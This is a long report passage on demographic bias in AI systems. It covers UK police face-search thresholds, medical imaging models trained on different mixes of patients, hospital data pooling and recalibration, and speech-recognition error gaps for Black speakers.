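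These studies seem to conflict mostly because they measured different things. Bahiru and colleagues compared races on a gender-guessing task, in which a model that has seen few Black women can easily learn a wrong rule about what women look like. The others studied face matching, in which the model has to tell individuals apart and the visible details of a face matter more. The studies also used different test pictures and defined the gap differently. A spread in accuracy between four racial groups can shrink because the worst-served group gains or because the best-served group loses, and reporting only the spread makes the two look equally good. Nobody has yet tested gender guessing and face matching on the same people, with the same training mixes and the same measure, so it is hard to say how much the findings disagree.

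### What government tests show about products in use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit. Its first large report on demographic effects (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) covered 189 algorithms and more than 18 million pictures. When an algorithm compared two pictures of different people, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms from Asian companies showed no such difference between Asian and white faces.

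Grother took this as an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might give fairer results. The evidence is suggestive because a company in China probably trains on many more Chinese faces than one in Europe does. But the companies did not disclose their training data, and they differ in other ways.

More recent figures show large improvements. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that in NIST's tests of the German company Cognitec's software, the false match rate for the worst-served group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024. Cognitec told the publication that several upgrades had made its software more accurate and much less biased. The only change it described was a new component for finding the face in a picture, and the article does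 not mention training data.

Customers get these improvements only if they install the newer software. British police search the Police National Database with version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which dates from 2020, although the company had reached version 5.9 by 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says forces make about 25,000 face searches a month. Each search compares a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security or doorbell camera, with about 19 million pictures that police took of people in custody. Trained staff look at the possible matches, and an investigator is supposed to find other evidence before acting on a match.

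### The threshold in a police search

The software scores the similarity of the two faces in each comparison and returns only pictures that score above any threshold the operator sets. A lower threshold finds more of the people who are in the database, but it also returns more people who only look similar. If the software gives higher scores to pairs of different people from one group, using the same threshold for everyone will produce more false matches in that group.

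The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested version 5.5 for the Home Office and described the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used pictures of 401 people who had agreed to take part, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers from six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. In 3,513 searches, the person was in the database. In another 3,914, the person was not, so any result above the threshold was a false positive.

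| Threshold | True match found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The same software can look fair or very unfair depending on its threshold and on how the disparity is measured. When the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate falls from more than 100 to about 4, but the difference between them grows from 5 percentage points to 39. The rates clearly differ, but the ratio at 0.80 is unreliable because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as itself.

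As with Face++ in 2018, the averages hide which groups the errors affect most. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 3.0% for Asian women and 0.4% for Black men. At the strictest threshold, 0.90, the inequality is in missed matches instead. The software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. A missed match usually doesn't harm the person the software fails to find, but it may harm the victim of the crime.

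False positives harm people in the database, whom police may wrongly suspect. Most of those wrongly matched belong to the same group as the person in the search picture, so the harm to each group also depends on whom the police look for. The laboratory calculated what would happen at a threshold of 0.70 if the search pictures had the same mix of people as arrests in 2020–22. The table compares each group's share of those arrests with its share of the wrong people at the top of the results.

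| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top results |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

If the police had instead searched for equal numbers from each group, Black women would have made up 37% of the wrong top results. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the search pictures can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. Better training data would not change that mix.

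The Home Office and the police will not disclose the threshold they use, but the Home Office says the software finds over 99% of true matches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which reduced it substantially. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

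That is a much steeper fall than the laboratory's figures suggest, since moving from 0.80 to 0.90 in its test lost only about 7% of true matches. Either most of the leads that disappeared were false, which would favour the stricter setting, or real search pictures are so much worse than the test pictures that even true matches score low, in which case the stricter setting would lose many of them. The police documents, as Wilding and Boffey describe them, do not show which explanation is right. They record that forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned because of a false match.

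The data protection regulator was not told about the bias either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said that the office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

Police also use live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The laboratory's Tony Mansfield told a parliamentary committee that the Metropolitan Police's system, made by the Japanese company NEC, began to show bias against Black people at low thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. He believed the police did not use such settings. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2026), a minister said that the false alert rate in the laboratory's test was 1 in 6,000 with 10,000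 people on the list, and that there were no statistically significant differences by gender, age or ethnicity at the settings police use.

### The replacement

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's for searches of custody pictures. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) applies the same test to the new algorithm. The algorithm's highest score for two strangers was 3,051, and its lowest for two pictures of the same person was 3,981. Any threshold between those scores finds everybody and produces no false positives, so error rates do not differ between groups.

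Gaps return outside that range. The two companies' scores use different scales, so the fairest comparison uses settings with similar overall false positive rates.

| False positives | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

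Errors are spread much more evenly with Idemia's algorithm. Black women still have the highest error rate, but the differences at this setting are not statistically significant. At a much stricter threshold, the algorithm found 95% of true matches overall, 95% for Black men and 90% for Black women. The difference between Black men and Black women was statistically significant.

The perfect result in the middle range is less conclusive than it sounds. The laboratory identified the ideal thresholds from the same searches on which it reports the perfect score. The test also included only 60 Black women. If 5% of Black women were prone to a false match, a test of that size would still find none about one time in twenty. The clear gap between the two sets of scores is reassuring, but it may well narrow in use. The real database is about a hundred times as large as the test database, which gives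 each search far more chances to find a lookalike, and pictures from security cameras are often worse than the test pictures. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that officials will also draw on other evidence when they choose the settings, and will monitor the results.

The comparison also does not show why the gap shrank. The laboratory could run the program Idemia supplied, but neither company's training data is public. The new algorithm may have been trained on more pictures of Black and Asian women, or it may equally have a better architecture, better face detection or more training data overall. The Home Office obtained a fairer system without having to collect training data. It made performance in its own tests a condition of the competition between suppliers.

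The replacement was not yet in use in November 2026. Wilding and Boffey had reported that the Home Office expected it to be operational during 2026, and in February a minister said operational testing was still to come. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says a new algorithm for these searches will be available for forces to roll out from 2027. It describes the algorithm as "without bias", a stronger claim than the laboratory made.

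Until then, the main protection against a false match is the person who checks it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising a Guardian report on an inspection, says the inspectors found that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often. They also found that some officers had searched with blurred pictures, and that some investigators did not know a match is only a lead and had acted on one without enough further checks.

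## Evidence from medicine

Companies that sell face recognition rarely reveal their training data, but several hospitals have published large collections of X-rays, scans and patient records. Researchers can use these collections to train the same medical model on different mixes of patients and see which groups benefit.

### Chest X-rays of men and women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the share of women in the training data for a model that detects 14 chest conditions. They used a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each training set, while the number of images and of cases of each disease stayed the same. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different patients and tested every model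 on men and women separately.

The measure of performance was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Models trained on one sex did worse on the other. When one sex made up only 25% of the training data, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. Raising a sex's share above half brought it no further gain. A model trained only on women did no better for women than one trained on equal numbers of women and men, so balancing the data did not reduce performance for either sex. Two other network designs and a second dataset, CheXpert, showed the same pattern.

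Alloula and colleagues, by contrast, found that the mix of sexes had almost no effect on how well their model detected fluid around the lungs. Their model had already learned from both sexes before they changed the mix, and they studied one condition instead of 14. Ceccon and colleagues' results fit both studies, because the gap between the sexes was widest when no women were left in the training data.

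Including both sexes has helped with some other diseases too. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma among patients with nonalcoholic fatty liver disease from electronic health records* describes a liver cancer model trained on men's records, which had an AUC of 0.93 for men and 0.83 for women. Training on both sexes gave better results than training on either alone. In *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms*, using equal numbers of men and women raised the AUC for women in all five comparisons, in one case from 0.83 to 0.90. The AUC for men also rose. The researchers had picked men whose aneurysms were as wide as the women's, so the equal numbers may not fully explain the improvement.

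### Skin disease on dark skin

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, built Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a test set of 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics. A biopsy had established whether each lesion was malignant. The set includes 208 pictures of light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II) and 207 of dark skin (types V and VI). The researchers matched these two groups as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and date, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from one group having diseases that are harder to diagnose.

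They tested three existing algorithms, then fine-tuned two of them on DDI images. They could not fine-tune the third, ModelDerm, because it was available only through an online service. The table gives the AUC for telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Algorithm | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
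| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm, a model that classifies skin lesions, was no better than guessing on dark skin. At its usual threshold, it caught 69% of the malignant lesions on light skin and 23% on dark skin. Training methods designed to make models fairer did not narrow the gap, but training DeepDerm on a few hundred suitable pictures closed it.

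Some of DeepDerm's improvement probably had nothing to do with skin tone. Its AUC also rose by 0.11 on light skin, which suggests that it was partly adapting to Stanford's smartphone photographs. HAM 10000 is the more convincing case, because its AUC rose by 0.20 on dark skin and only 0.02 on light skin. Both algorithms still fell well short of the 0.88 and 0.92 they scored on their original test data. There were also only 48 malignant lesions on dark skin, so the 23% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

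The biopsies mattered as much as the choice of patients. When three dermatologists judged the same photographs by eye, their majority verdict identified 72% of the malignant lesions on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. Among common diseases, the figures were 93% and 62%. Adding thousands more photographs of dark skin that dermatologists had labeled by eye would therefore also add label bias.

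Later developers have followed this approach. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* describes a model fine-tuned on 31,219 diverse images, which chose the correct label out of nine 47% of the time. However, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis Using Clinical, Dermoscopic, and Smartphone Images*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found good performance overall (an AUC of about 0.88) but generally lower accuracy on darker skin. According to the review *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, dark skin is still significantly under-represented in the large public archives on which most models depend.

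### Gaps that remain when the training data is all female

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias...?*, used the same two X-ray collections as Larrazabal and colleagues. Some patients had more than a hundred X-rays and could dominate the training, so Weng and colleagues kept one X-ray per patient. They trained models on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female.

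The share of women in the training data affected the results, strongly for some diseases. But for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in the NIH collection, the models worked better for men whatever the share of women, even when trained only on data from women. In CheXpert, the same condition showed the opposite pattern.

One theory for the gap was that breast tissue hides part of the lungs, which also causes difficulty for human radiologists, according to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024). Weng and colleagues removed the breasts by cropping the bottom two fifths of every image, and the gap remained. Anatomy also cannot easily explain why the gap reversed between collections. When they tested models across collections, a large gap appeared only on NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on. Adding more women to the training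 data could hardly have closed a gap that came from the test images or their labels.

Wrong labels are one possible cause. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it could label a patient healthy because the report said "no change from previous". *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes another possible cause. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up on later X-rays, and models learn to use the drain to detect the condition. They do worse on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and on patients with a drain but no collapsed lung. If one sex has more of these patients in the test data, the model will look biased against that sex.

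Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex for Abdominal Organ Segmentation*, found a case where leaving women out improved the results for women. Their models traced the outlines of organs on CT scans. In each of two public datasets, they trained one model only on men and another on the same number of women. In one dataset, the model trained on women traced men's kidneys about 6% less accurately than the model trained on men. In the other, the model trained on men traced women's left kidneys about 1% more accurately than the model trained on women. By a measure that focuses on the worst errors along the outline, the errors of the model trained on men were about a quarter as large.

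The researchers suggest that variety in anatomy matters more than recorded sex. In the first dataset, men's kidneys varied more in size than women's, so a model trained on men learned from a wider range of kidneys. The idea is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. The researchers made 64 comparisons across both sexes, two age bands, four organs, two datasets and two measures, and about three of these would look significant by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because both datasets showed a similar result for the left kidneys of people under 50.

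The evidence on heart disease is equally mixed. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* reports that sex-balanced training data lowered accuracy for heart failure from 84% to 76%. For coronary artery disease, it raised accuracy from 86% to 88% and cut the share of sick women the models missed from 25% to 5%. The heart failure models were trained on fewer than 300 patients, so the drop may not be reliable, but the researchers also suspect that some signs relate to disease differently in men and women, which would make a simple model trained on both sexes less accurate. In *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025), the mix of sexes in the training data made little difference to either of two kinds of model, but one, a neural network, was significantly more accurate for men.

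### Pooling data from several hospitals

Hospitals with few patients from some group often look for records elsewhere. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding a second hospital's X-rays to the first hospital's training data. They used four public collections and nine labels, which gave 108 combinations of first hospital, second hospital and disease. They measured each model's accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals, and recorded the lowest of the four results.

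Adding data from the second hospital lowered this worst accuracy in 47 of the 108 cases, even though the model would be tested at that hospital. When the total number of images was kept fixed, this accuracy fell in about half the cases.

The cause was usually a false cue. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one collection and 1.3% in another, so a model can improve its guesses by identifying the hospital. This is easy for a neural network. Compton and colleagues trained one to tell two pairs of hospitals apart with 99.6% accuracy from an 8×8-pixel patch.

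Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of patients at hospital A and 1% at hospital B have pneumonia, and that a shadow on the lung is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. A patient with the shadow then has a 53% chance of pneumonia at A and a 9% chance at B. A model that can identify the hospital and flags patients whose probability of pneumonia is above 50% will flag every patient with the shadow at A and none at B, even those who are ill. Its probabilities are correct, but among patients with the shadow, all the missed cases are at B. If B mostly serves one ethnic group, the missed cases will be mostly in that group.

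Compton and colleagues then removed healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the disease rates matched. This improved the worst accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, but the pooled data beat a single hospital's in only 33 of those. In the 61 cases where pooling had already helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discarded data. Pooling nearly always helped with enlarged hearts, which are easier to detect, but often hurt with pneumonia.

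### Twelve hospitals' intensive care records

Tan and colleagues asked the same question about ethnic groups. They used data from 12 US hospitals in a public database, each with more than 2,000 intensive care patients. Black patients made up 1% of patients at one hospital and 53% at another. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients to the training data, either from one of the other hospitals or from the same one, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. In further runs, they added only the patients from a single group.

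At one hospital, every addition of training data improved accuracy for Black and white patients, but nearly all of them reduced it for patients recorded as "other". At another, adding data helped white patients but sometimes made the model much worse for Black patients, even when the new records came from the same hospital. Adding more of a hospital's own data usually helped, but data from at least one other hospital typically helped more.

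The researchers looked for a rule for choosing which data a hospital should add. They tried choosing the source with the largest share of patients from the group, the source with the most patients from the group, and the most similar hospital. They measured similarity by training a second model to tell the two hospitals' patients apart (the harder this is, the more similar the hospitals are). None of the three rules predicted how much a group would gain with either logistic regression or a model built from decision trees. With a neural network that reads records as a sequence, all three predicted the gains for Black patients, but not for any other group.

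These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the groups were small. At the hospital where "other" patients did badly, they made up 5% of the total, so a test on 400 people would include about 20 of them. One changed prediction moves accuracy for 20 people by five points, enough to hide a modest benefit from increasing their share of the training data. A second experiment, on predicting deaths at a Boston hospital, has the same problem. Adding records of planned admissions to the training data for a model of urgent admissions raised overall accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered accuracy for Hispanic patients by 1.1 points, but the urgent records covered only 16 Hispanic patients.

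One quantity did track accuracy. The researchers call it mean discrepancy, and it is the difference between the share of a group for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who actually have it. If 20 of 100 patients die and the model predicts eight deaths, the discrepancy is 12 points. The model must then be wrong about at least 12 people, so its accuracy cannot exceed 88%. In general,

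accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy.

When added data reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, accuracy for that group tended to rise. This is partly arithmetic, and a low discrepancy does not guarantee accuracy. If 20 people died and a model predicted 20 deaths, all among people who survived, it would have no discrepancy but would be wrong about 40 people.

Tan and colleagues recommend adding the source that reduces a group's discrepancy most. To find it, a hospital has to retrain the model with each candidate source and check the predictions against known outcomes, but it could then measure accuracy directly. The finding is more useful for explaining why adding some sources does harm. The model learns a death rate from them that is wrong for the group.

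### How recalibration works

A hospital can also correct wrong rates after training by recalibration, which changes the rate each score stands for but leaves the model as it is. Tan and colleagues did this with isotonic regression.

1. Set aside some patients whose outcomes are known. Tan and colleagues used 200.
2. Run the model on them and sort them by score.
3. Compare the scores with the share of patients who actually had the outcome.
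4. If patients with higher scores had a lower rate than those just below them, merge the two sets and use their joint rate.
5. When a new patient arrives, replace the model's score with the rate for that score.

In this invented example, the model exaggerates the risk of death.

| Model's score | Patients | Deaths | Actual rate | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 6 | 15% | 0.125 |
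| 0.5 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 14 | 35% | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the original model predicts 120 deaths among these 200 patients, of whom 50 died. The recalibrated model predicts 40, and accuracy rises from 57% to 79%. But the recalibrated model also misses 26 of the 50 deaths, up from 8. A hospital that wants early warnings would have to lower the threshold, and it could not tell this from accuracy alone.

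The next table shows how much accuracy changed in Tan and colleagues' experiment when they added the best, median and worst source for each group.

| Group | Source added | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Best | +4.2% | +3.4% |
| | Median | +0.6% | +1.5% |
| | Worst | −4.1% | −5.9% |
| Other | Best | +6.1% | +8.7% |
| | Median | +1.2% | +0.1% |
| | Worst | −3.4% | −13.0% |
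| White | Best | +2.3% | +2.8% |
| | Median | +0.7% | +2.2% |
| | Worst | −3.4% | +1.2% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing the data well and then recalibrating generally works best. Recalibration improved every row of results for white patients, but the case for it is weaker for the other groups. It slightly reduced the best result for Black patients, within the margin of error, and made the worst results worse for both Black and "other" patients. A likely reason is that the 200 patients used for recalibration came from the same mix as the training data, so at most hospitals most of them were white. A group with a 5% share would have about ten people in the sample, and the correction would mainly fit everyone else.

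The researchers also argue that choosing the right source matters more than recalibrating, because the best source without recalibration usually beat the worst source with it. Comparing the best source with the worst favours their conclusion from the start. A hospital can also do both, and recalibrating costs much less than obtaining another hospital's records.

Recalibrating models separately for each sex or ethnic group would address the problem with the shared correction, but it requires enough known outcomes from each group. Separate recalibration matters most where the disease is more common in one group. In *ECG classification with convolutional neural networks demonstrates resilience to sex-imbalances in data*, changing the mix of men and women barely affected how well models classified ECGs, and calibration differed between the sexes only when their disease rates differed.

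Thresholds can create a gap between groups even when a model ranks patients better. AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes* describes a pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.88 for men and 0.84 for women. Sex-balanced sampling, combined with a penalty for using sex, narrowed some differences without lowering the overall AUC. But the share of pneumonia cases caught rose more for men than for women, which widened that gap. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) likewise attributes the differences to using one threshold for everybody.

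### When the model moves to a new hospital

A threshold that treats two groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another. Suppose a model misses 10 of every 100 sick patients in each group. In group A, another 5 score just above the threshold, and in group B another 20 do. If the scanner at a new hospital lowers every patient's score by the same small amount, these patients will fall below the threshold, and the same model will miss 15 of every 100 sick patients in group A and 30 in group B.

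Effects like this may help explain why the fairness gains in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) did not carry over to new data. A developer's fairness test is therefore poor evidence of how fair the model will be at a hospital that buys it. *Machine learning for medical imaging* criticises the common practice of testing a model on a random part of the same collection that supplied its training data, and says the test data should match the patients the model will serve.

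The drop in accuracy can be large for everyone. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that in a 2019 international skin-image competition, the best algorithm's accuracy, averaged over diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on pictures meant to reflect ordinary clinics. The meta-analysis of 18 skin studies also found much lower performance in community clinics and on smartphone pictures, the conditions under which people without a dermatologist nearby would use such a tool.

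Daneshjou and colleagues saw the threshold fail in this way. On its own test data, HAM 10000 detected 68% of malignant lesions. At the same threshold, it classified most DDI lesions as benign, whatever the skin tone, even though it ranked them better than the other two algorithms did. A clinic could set a new threshold using its own patients, but it would need enough confirmed cases from each group, which accumulate slowly. The 48 malignant lesions on dark skin in DDI came from ten years of biopsies at Stanford.

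## Evidence from speech, language and image models

A company that trains a language model on billions of web pages rarely knows anything about the people who wrote them, so it cannot count groups, fill quotas or calculate weights for each group. A hospital can, because it knows the age and sex of most of its patients. The company can instead guess a writer's group from something in the data, such as dialect. It can also change its rules for which pages to keep, or add a smaller dataset from people who have said which groups they belong to. The effects of these methods are easiest to measure in speech recognition, because every recording carries an accent and a careful listener can establish what the speaker said.

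### The error gap for Black speakers

Researchers usually compare the software's text with a human transcript and calculate

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken.

If someone says 20 words and the software gets two wrong, drops one and adds one, the word error rate is 4/20, or 20%. The rate can exceed 100% because the software can add any number of words that nobody said.

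*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The study compared excerpts matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and Black men had the highest rate, at 41%. Transcripts had error rates above 50%, which could make them useless, for 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

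The recognisers of the time combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Either could have caused the gap. Koenecke and colleagues tested the second possibility with public language models, which rated "he a pastor", a normal construction in African American English, as much less likely than "he's a pastor". Overall, though, the models predicted the Black speakers' excerpts more easily, partly because those speakers had used fewer different words. The researchers then compared 206 phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, such as "and my mother was a". The error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers, which points to the acoustic models. Koenecke and colleagues inferred that the models had probably been trained on too little audio from Black speakers,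 but they did not have the companies' training data.

Old tape recorders may explain part of the gap, since error rates were highest in Princeville, North Carolina, where interviewers had used cassettes. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, ran OpenAI's Whisper on tapes from Princeville and got an error rate of 56%. The rate was 29% on a professionally recorded documentary about the same town, in which Black residents talked about everyday subjects. However, Koenecke and colleagues found a median error rate of 31% in Washington, where the interviewers used digital recorders, compared with 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites with white speakers. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used the fewest features of African American English, the median was only 20%. Dialect seems to matter a good deal even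 when the recordings are clear.

Another objection to the 2020 result is that the Black speakers came from the East and the white speakers from California. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) used speakers from one region, the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate across four commercial systems was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Mexican Americans. The systems differed widely. Apple's error rate was 24% for African Americans and 14% for white speakers, while Amazon's was 9% and 7%.

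### Training on more Black speech

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on part of the archive from which the 2020 study took its recordings of Black speakers. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues fine-tuned it on recordings of mathematics tutors (*It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, 2025). Garg, Huo and colleagues fine-tuned a Google recogniser on voice searches (*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, 2023). The table gives word error rates.

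| Experiment | Speech in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezema and colleagues | Black tutors | 44% | 35% |
| | White tutors | 32% | 28% |
| Garg and colleagues | African American English | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| | Mainstream American English | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Same archive | 34% | 27% |
| | Documentary | 29% | 82% |

The tutors' experiment shows that transcription errors can affect how speakers are assessed. The tutoring organisation used Whisper to transcribe lessons, and a second model counted good teaching habits, such as asking a pupil to explain an answer. The second model found these habits in 25.5% of Black tutors' remarks and 22.2% of white tutors' remarks when it used human transcripts. With Whisper's transcripts, both figures fell to about 20%, eliminating the Black tutors' lead. Ezema and colleagues had matched the recordings for background noise, so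 poor audio is an unlikely explanation.

They then fine-tuned Whisper on about 8,000 remarks from each group. Its word error rate fell for both groups, and the gap between them narrowed from 12 points to 7. The second model's accuracy improved for Black tutors and stayed the same for white tutors. They could use equal numbers of remarks only because the tutors had stated their race.

Google did not know the race or dialect of the people behind its anonymised voice searches, so Garg and colleagues had software guess.

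1. They trained a classifier to recognise African American English, using about 43 hours of it from interviews and YouTube, along with recordings of other American speech.
2. They ran it on untranscribed searches from the South and from the 70 largest metropolitan areas, and kept about 8.4 million that it scored as African American English.
3. A larger speech model transcribed these searches, which gave them labels.
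4. They fine-tuned the recogniser on the result.

Among the searches that people had already transcribed for Google, only about one in a thousand came from the South and had been labeled African American English by the classifier. The error rate for African American English was 25% higher than for mainstream English before fine-tuning and 15% higher afterward.

Garg and colleagues found that 3 million Southern searches narrowed the gap more than 5.5 million searches from the big cities did, and concluded that simply adding more data does not help. Their figures support this less clearly. With Southern searches alone, the gap shrank to 11% partly because the error rate for mainstream English rose to 5.5%. Using both sources gave the lowest error rate for each dialect, so here too the model with the lowest error rates did not have the smallest gap.

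The classifier also chose the test recordings, so the improvement applies to speakers it can identify. On one set of 100 searches it found 95% of the African American English, but on a larger set it found 31%. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, by Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, describes a different approach at Amazon, where developers look for groups of speakers for whom the recogniser works poorly and then target fixes at those groups.

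The documentary result in the table illustrates the risk of fine-tuning on a small, uniform collection. Fine-tuning on the archive improved Whisper's results on other recordings from the archive but made it almost useless on the documentary, even though the speakers came from a town that the archive covers. Li and colleagues retrained only the layers that produce the text and left the layers that process sound unchanged. If Whisper's weakness lies in processing sound, they may have retrained the wrong layers. The documentary supplied only 316 remarks, but a rise of 53 points is too large to be chance. Coats, in *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, also reports a 37% average reduction in errors, but this was on new recordings from the archive used for training, so it is weak evidence of how the model will do elsewhere.

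Voice searches probably also contain less of some speakers' dialect than they use at home, because people whom a recogniser keeps misunderstanding may slow down or change their accent when they talk to it. This is a reason to go out and record people. Heldreth (2023) announced such a project, Elevate Black Voices, in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*. Researchers from Howard University and Google collected 600 hours of African American English from people in 32 states. That is about 14 times as much as Garg and colleagues had for their classifier, and it comes from many more places. According to JBHE's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition*, the data would go first to researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, and Google would use it to improve its existing products.

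### Whether growth closes the gap

Waiting for larger datasets to include everyone may not be enough to close the gaps between accents in speech recognition. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. It compared error rates for a standard American or British accent with those for the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap was between 9 and 26 points, and it narrowed significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets.

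Progress was uneven partly because some new systems were much worse than older ones for particular accents. Meta's MMS was built to cover more than 1,000 languages, yet on one set its error rate for English speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, was 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model's. Error rates for standard American English were steadier. Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports covered accents at all, so a developer could make a system worse for these speakers without noticing. Sixteen systems from different companies are too few to rule out a modest improvement, and choosing the worst accent in each set makes the gaps look large. Still, the study gives little support for simply waiting for newer systems to close the gaps.

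Results for five open systems suggest that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), the smallest system, a version of Whisper, had the lowest error rate on conversational African American English, 28.5%. The researchers think its larger and more varied training data explains this. Two other systems, trained on a smaller and a larger part of a single collection, had error rates of 56.4% and 55.3% respectively.

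### New recordings in African languages

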